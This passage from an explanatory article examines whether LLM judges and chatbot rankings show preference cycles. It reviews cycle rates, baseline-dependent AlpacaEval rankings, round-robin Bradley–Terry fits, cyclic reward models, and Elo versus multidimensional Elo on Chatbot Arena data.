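Jahan and colleagues tested newer judges on long answers to questions that call for an explanation. They report cycles among three answers to the same question in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5.

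These rates look much higher than GPT-4-Turbo's, but the two studies count differently. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A beating B and B beating C. If B beats both A and C, no result between A and C could complete a cycle. Every cycle is testable under this rule, but only a third of consistent rankings are if the answers come in random order. Coin flips would then produce cycles in 50 per cent of testable triples, compared with 25 per cent of all triples. If the reported rates are shares of testable triples, they correspond to roughly 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 per cent of all triples. GPT-4o's figure would then fall within the range Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo.

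GPT-4o, the most consistent of the three judges, agreed with human preferences 69 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the other two. A low rate of cycles does not guarantee good judgement, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

### From answers to systems

A cycle among systems does not imply a cycle among their answers to any one prompt, or vice versa. In the earlier example with three prompt types, every prompt had a clear ranking, but the systems formed a cycle overall. Conversely, suppose A's answer beats B's, B's beats C's and C's beats A's on one prompt, and all three results are reversed on the next. Each prompt then has a cycle, but the systems are tied overall.

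Even if all cycles ran the same way, they would have little effect at the rates in these studies. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate was 2.86 per cent of prompts. If three equally good systems had cycles at that rate, and every cycle favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, each system would beat the next 51.4 per cent of the time overall. Detecting that difference would take about 3,200 prompts, four times as many as AlpacaEval has.

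Xu and colleagues found no cycle among their 20 systems, which form 1,140 triples. When they used one randomly chosen judgement per prompt instead of the average of four, a cycle appeared. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. The answers were the same in both analyses, so this cycle came from noise and position bias in the judging.

The results were not perfectly additive either. GPT-4-Turbo, which was both a contestant and the judge, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the results were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent, which gives a curl of 0.19. If each win rate came from 805 independent votes, that curl would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

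### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval usually compares every system with a single baseline, a design that cannot reveal cycles. If results were additive and free of noise, every baseline would give the same ranking. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only four systems held the same position in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61 per cent of positions on average.

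They attribute this to non-transitivity, but the systems formed no cycle that could have caused it. Noise and smaller departures from additivity can both reorder similar systems. A very weak baseline makes reordering more likely, because nearly every system beats it almost every time, so their win rates differ only slightly.

As a remedy, they ran a round robin and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's using Spearman's correlation, which depends on how far apart each system's two ranks are, and Kendall's, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in the same order.

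| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in a different order from Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 of 190 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 of 190 |
| One baseline, adjusted for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 of 190 |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 of 190 |

With the length adjustment, the round robin raised the Spearman correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent, which amounts to putting four more pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena. Adjusting for length raised the correlation much more, partly because the Chatbot Arena ranking used for comparison was adjusted for style. The round robin's gain isn't evidence for models that can represent cycles, because Bradley–Terry can't represent them. The round robin averages over 19 opponents, which reduces the influence of any one unusual matchup, but it also uses many more judgements.

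A full round robin requires many comparisons, so Xu and colleagues also tested a smaller schedule that matches each new system mainly against systems with similar ratings. A system added to a pool of 20 then faces five opponents instead of 20. The rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well, but the smaller schedule has fewer loops and would be a poor choice for studying matchups.

Correlations above 95 per cent also depend on having systems of very different quality. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 100 English prompts, using the 20 systems with the most votes in a more recent Arena release. Their prompted judges reached correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with the human ranking, and the highest had a 95 per cent interval from 0.47 to 0.92. A gain of 1.4 points would be impossible to detect among strong systems of similar quality.

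### Does modelling matchups improve prediction?

The case for richer models looks strongest when judging individual answers. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model scored higher than both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests how well reward models tell good answers from bad ones. They highlight a gain of 1.23 per cent with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. The hybrid model did especially well on prompts with several equally acceptable answers.

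The gain may have little to do with cycles. When one answer is right and the others are wrong, the correct preferences contain no cycle for a model to learn. The extra latent numbers could make the model better at recognising good answers. The model also assigns these numbers to answers rather than systems, so the result doesn't show that ratings fail to capture an advantage one chatbot has over another.

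Huang and colleagues also used their preference model to train a chatbot, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and did better than chatbots trained with the two rival models. But they changed both the training method and the preference model, so the cyclic part of the model may not explain the better result.

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test for whole systems, comparing Elo with multidimensional Elo on 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 systems. Each method predicted every vote before being updated on it. The table shows the average log-loss. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. The last method in the table keeps a separate win rate for every pair, starting each pair with ten imaginary games split evenly.

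| Results | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StarCraft* | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| *Hearthstone* | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Sparse data explain the results for *StarCraft* and tennis, where multidimensional Elo had to learn eight numbers per player from a few dozen games. Tang and colleagues confirmed this by generating sparse and dense data from the same win probabilities. The richer model did better only when players had many games, very roughly a thousand or more each.

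Chatbot Arena has five times as many games per player as the card game *Hearthstone*, where the richer model beat Elo, so sparse data can't be the main reason that Elo did slightly better on the arena. Tang and colleagues also fitted both models to all the arena votes at once, so that neither was penalized for errors made while learning, and the two fits were almost equally good. The votes contained very little matchup structure for the richer model to capture. Matchups evidently matter more in *Hearthstone*, where the players are 27 types of deck.

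Small matchup effects barely change the log-loss, though. A matchup component of 0.1 logits, or 17 Elo points, would lower it by only about 0.001, while Elo ratings lower it by 0.032 compared with a coin flip. The 0.1-logit component would make up about 4 per cent of the variation in win logits and would be easy to miss in a plot of the two fits.

The multidimensional model in this test was also at a disadvantage because it had no separate rating. It consisted of four planar terms and had to learn average skill through products of latent numbers. A model with a rating and one planar term would be a fairer test of whether matchups add anything beyond skill, since it would have fewer parameters and could start from a good Elo fit.

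Tang and colleagues rejected Bradley–Terry for the arena votes. In their main test, a planar term fitted to half of the votes helped predict the other half (p = 0.001). With 1.49 million votes, even a very small effect can produce a p-value that low. The test also included no ratings alongside the planar term, so the term could have been describing a ranking in which some systems are more consistent than others, without any cycle.
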